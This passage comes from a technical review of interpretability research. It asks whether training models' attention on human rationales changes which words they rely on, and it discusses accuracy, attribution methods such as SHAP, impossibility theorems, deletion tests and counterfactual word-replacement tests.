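| Only attention moves, but predictions change | Changed | Unclear | Unclear without a test of that cue |
| All attributions move toward the rationale | Changed, if a function-only method moved | Probably increased | Unclear without a test of that cue |
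| Nothing moves | No sign of a change | No sign of an increase | No sign of a decrease |

The SST results of Ferreira and colleagues come closest to a case where only the attention changed. They are good evidence against a large change in which words the model relies on, but equal accuracy doesn't show that two models make the same predictions. Two sentiment classifiers that are each 94% accurate could disagree on as many as 12% of the texts if they make their mistakes on different ones. Researchers could count these disagreements and compare them with those between two models trained without attention supervision from different seeds.

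If predictions change by more than that, the model's function has changed, whatever the other attributions show. This happened in Herrewijnen and colleagues' planted-cue experiment, where BERT's behaviour on flipped reviews improved but SHAP's AUC stayed flat. So the flat AUC doesn't show that supervision affected only attention.

A change in SHAP or gradient scores that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds implies that the function the model computes has changed, because these scores depend only on that function. A rise in rollout or ALTI scores is weaker evidence of such a change, since both methods use the attention weights that training adjusted.

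If the score doesn't change after training, the training may have failed to reach its target, as it mostly did on the long film reviews in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments. Or the unsupervised model may already have relied on the rationale words, leaving little room for improvement. An unchanged score of .95 could mean that supervision was unnecessary, while an unchanged score of .5 could mean that the attribution method was too noisy to detect a shift.

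### Does better accuracy show better reliance?

Improved accuracy on unfamiliar texts after attention supervision may indicate that the model now relies on the right words. The best support for this inference comes from Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT on the 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs of e-SNLI, where models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, a well-known shortcut.

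The training target combined the words annotators highlighted with the words in their written explanations. Training supervised three attention heads in the final layer, and the results are averages over 25 seeds. SNLI-hard contains test pairs that a model given only the hypothesis got wrong. HANS contains pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail. MultiNLI draws on other kinds of text, and people wrote ANLI to be difficult for models.

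| Test set | Accuracy, unsupervised | Accuracy, supervised | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | −3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | −3.8% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | −3.3% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | −3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | −3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | +0.6% |

Stacey and colleagues also trained models on shuffled targets, which assigned the same weights to different words in the sentence. These models did worse than models without attention supervision on SNLI, SNLI-hard and both MultiNLI sets. The gains from human rationales therefore depended on which words the annotators chose. Random words also helped in many of Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments, but mostly with small training sets.

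Stacey and colleagues use the attention weights to explain the gains. In the final layer, the classification token gave 23% of its attention to the premise and the separator after it in the unsupervised model, and 51% in the model with all 12 heads supervised. The premise's share also rose in the layer below, which had no attention loss. Stacey and colleagues suggest that this greater focus on the premise may be why accuracy rose more on SNLI-hard than on SNLI as a whole.

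Two of Stacey and colleagues' results make this explanation less convincing. First, accuracy rose by more percentage points on SNLI-hard than on the full SNLI test set, but errors fell by almost the same proportion on both. If supervision had mainly weakened the hypothesis shortcut, errors should have fallen proportionally more on SNLI-hard, where the shortcut fails. Second, because they shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately, the shuffled target gave the premise as much attention as the original did, yet accuracy on SNLI-hard fell to 78.84. If training on the shuffled target did shift attention to the premise, that shift can't be enough to explain the gain.

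Their experiment shows that the annotators' words improved the function BERT learned. It doesn't show that BERT relied more on those words, because it included no other attribution on the supervised model and no test of how the model's predictions respond to changes in the premise. Learning which words an annotator would mark could also improve the model's hidden states in general, as training on a related task might. A simple check would be to replace each premise with an unrelated one and count how many predictions change, since none would change if the model used only the hypothesis.

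In later experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, accuracy on unfamiliar reviews rose slightly when training changed only the attention, and fell when constrained rollout changed the other attributions too. They also compared the plausibility of the models' gradient × input attributions on these reviews, and found no correlation with F1 there.

For sentiment analysis, this is fairly strong evidence that accuracy doesn't show which words a model relies on. The evidence is weaker for sentence pairs, where a model may ignore one sentence, an obvious fault that supervision can correct. Stacey and colleagues also had about 80 times as many annotated examples. Their explanation could still be right, but an accuracy score can't establish it.

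### When does plausibility go with accuracy?

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) studied this question with models that answer questions about images. The models take in image regions, each containing a detected object, and human annotations mark the regions that matter for the answer. Their early attempts to supervise attention weren't effective, so they used other losses. VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones, and to have gradient scores that match the annotations and are low for unmarked regions.

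On a set of computer-generated images with an unfamiliar mix of questions and answers, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random annotations, accuracy was 33.3%, so the gain depended on using real annotations.

Across models, however, accuracy correlated only weakly with the average plausibility of the explanations (.14 ± .19). Ying and colleagues then divided four million individual predictions into three groups by the faithfulness of the explanation, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest plausibility to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

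A match between an attribution and the human annotation suggests that the model used the right parts of the input only if the attribution reflects what the model used. This is a concern for supervised attention, because training directly makes the attention plausible but may leave its faithfulness unchanged or worse.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is a correlation, and it concerns image regions, not words. Another of their results complicates it, because VisFIS raised accuracy but lowered the average plausibility of explanations (the rank correlation with human importance, times 100) from 28.8 to 22.7. A method that improves a model's answers can therefore make its explanations match human judgments less closely on average. Training with only the loss that aligns gradient scores with the annotations raised plausibility to 37.2, but its accuracy of 41.6% was lower than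 that of VisFIS.

Ying and colleagues also asked whether three tests of "right reasons" on familiar data could predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. The tests measured whether a model could answer from the marked regions, whether it was uncertain without them, and whether its answer stayed the same when unmarked regions changed. The correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar data was .863 using accuracy on familiar data alone, and .852 with all three tests added. So even if attention supervision improved which words a model relies on, its accuracy might not improve.

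### A theoretical limit

SHAP and integrated gradients have a more basic limitation, which *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) derives from two properties of these methods. Both methods are complete, which means their scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. They are also linear, which means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

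With one feature, completeness alone determines the score. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, the score must be f(1) − f(0). Compare three models:

| | f(0) | f(.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .5 | .9 | .9 | .9 | .4 |
| Model B | .5 | .8 | .9 | 1.0 | .4 |
| Model C | .9 | .9 | .9 | .9 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B responds to small changes in the input. Models A and C respond identically to small changes, but their scores differ because they behave differently at the baseline. When there are many features, linearity makes the same construction possible for one feature at a time.

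Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about tests. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near some input, such as being flat or rising, and decides from the feature's score. Let specificity be the chance of a correct decision, in the worst case, when the model is flat, and sensitivity the same chance when it is rising. For any rule based on the score,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

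A coin toss matches this bound exactly, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof requires a baseline far enough from the input and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training doesn't produce arbitrary models. To see how much this matters, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The researchers didn't test any text classifiers.

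The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, so it doesn't carry over directly to SHAP on text, where each word is only present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say it could extend to features with more than a few possible values. But SHAP has a similar problem with words. In the third section's example, "dull tedious remake", "dull" had a SHAP score of .35 even though deleting it alone didn't change the output, because "tedious" had the same effect. A model in which "dull" and "tedious" each add .35 would have the same SHAP scores, but deleting "dull" would lower its output by .35.

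This limits what a shift in SHAP scores can show about attention supervision. The model's function must have changed, but perhaps only for texts with most of their words missing, which the classifier wouldn't see in practice. Integrated gradients could likewise shift because the model's output changed near the all-zero baseline. A shift toward the rationale is a good reason to check how the model responds to real texts, but it can't replace that check.

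Equally accurate models can also rely on different words when those words are correlated. If "utterly" and "dull" almost always appear together in the training data, one model could rely on "utterly" and another on "dull". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. Rankings faithful to each model have to differ, so they can't be stable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Scoring "utterly dull" as a unit would avoid counting a harmless switch between the two words as a change in reliance.

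Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than a feature does, and we want to know whether changing that feature by up to .05 can change the output by at least .01. Their formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with n random queries is 1 − (1 − 2 × .01/.05)ⁿ, which is 92% for n = 5. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features can act together, to roughly 20,000 for ten features. Questions about particular words can require far fewer queries. For example, we can find out whether a label changes when "Spielberg" becomes "Scorsese" by running the classifier twice.

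### Why removing words is a weak test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also test the model directly, but on unnatural texts, which Kamp and colleagues note in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* can cause irregular behaviour. In one of their examples, the model assigned a higher probability of a positive label to the fragment "the greatest family-oriented" than to the full sentence. Replacing the other words with a mask token gave similar results to deleting them.

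When Kamp and colleagues kept only the human rationales, BERT's probability for the correct label fell on average across tasks, while ModernBERT's tended to rise. They suggest the two models may react differently to missing context, such as connecting words. If so, a difference in sufficiency between two models needn't mean they rely on different words.

This effect was large in Ying and colleagues' results on computer-generated images. Their ordinary model answered 48.8% of questions correctly when it was given only the regions that matter. Training on images with random regions replaced, without human annotations, raised this to 73.6%. Keeping the annotated regions during training raised it to 76.9%. So about 25 of the 28 points came from practice with incomplete images, and at most about three came from the human annotations.

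Attention supervision uses complete texts, so it gives a model no practice with incomplete ones. The problem is more serious for methods that train on incomplete texts, such as that of Resck and colleagues. LIME's explanations could become more plausible after such training partly because the model's outputs for incomplete texts become less erratic. A control model trained on texts with random words removed would show how much of the improvement depends on the rationales.

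### More direct tests

Researchers can reverse a planted cue and count how many predictions change with it, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did. They can also use the cue to evaluate attribution methods. If the label follows the punctuation in nearly every review, a faithful attribution should give the punctuation high scores. But punctuation is a very simple cue, and supervision may work differently on subtler ones, such as a director's name.

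For cues that occur naturally, researchers can replace single words and keep the text fluent. Suppose a model gives the review "Spielberg's film is moving" a .95 probability of being positive. The numbers below are invented:

| Review | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's film is moving | .95 | .95 |
| Scorsese's film is moving | .60 | .90 |
| Spielberg's film is tedious | .70 | .20 |

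Changing the director's name lowers the probability by .35 without supervision and by .05 with it, so the supervised model relies less on the name. Changing the rationale word lowers it by .25 without supervision and by .75 with it, so the supervised model relies more on that word. Because the two measurements are separate, a researcher can see one kind of change without the other. "Scorsese" may have particular associations in the training data, so it would be better to average over many names. Researchers should also check that each replacement changes the correct label only when it is meant to.

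Retraining is a third option. Kamp and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues (2019), who measured the effect of removing important features by training new models without them. Texts with words removed then resemble the new model's training data. But this measures what information the data contain, and the new model may use that information differently from the original model. If researchers remove "dull" from "dull tedious remake", the new model can learn to use "tedious", even if the original model ignored it.

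Retraining is more useful here as a reference point. A classifier trained on reviews without the spurious cue can't have learned to rely on it, so its performance is roughly what supervision would achieve if it removed all reliance on the cue. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether a partial improvement is close to the best possible.

### Have researchers used these tests after rationale training?

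The planted-cue experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues is the clearest published example. Eilertsen and colleagues used only deletion tests. Ying and colleagues cite a benchmark by Joshi and colleagues that tests rationale-trained text classifiers on several kinds of changed data, but it measures accuracy. No published study seems to replace single words in fluent text, for both supervised and unsupervised models, and check whether SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients reflect the same changes.

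The gap is wider for generative language models, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained versions of T5, a 220-million-parameter model, to produce both a label and a written explanation. They added noise to the input to test whether the labels and explanations got worse at similar noise levels. They also compared gradient attributions for the label and the explanation to test whether both depended on the same input words. The models did well on both tests.

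Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this association between label and explanation as necessary for a faithful explanation but not proof of one. The label and the explanation could depend on the same words for different reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't test whether training on human explanations had changed which words determined the label, which would require a comparison with a model trained on labels alone.

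*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could identify when a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. None scored above .66 in balanced accuracy, where guessing gives .50. Training with counterfactual supervision helped four open models distinguish answers that depended on a suggestion from answers that merely agreed with it. Training models to acknowledge such influences in their reasoning left the reports in their final answers near chance. Training only on user suggestions made the models worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information.

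These experiments trained models to report more accurately what information they depend on, whereas attention supervision tries to change what they depend on. No published experiment seems to have trained a large generative model's attention on human rationales and then used planted cues or word replacements to test whether its answers depend more on the words people marked.
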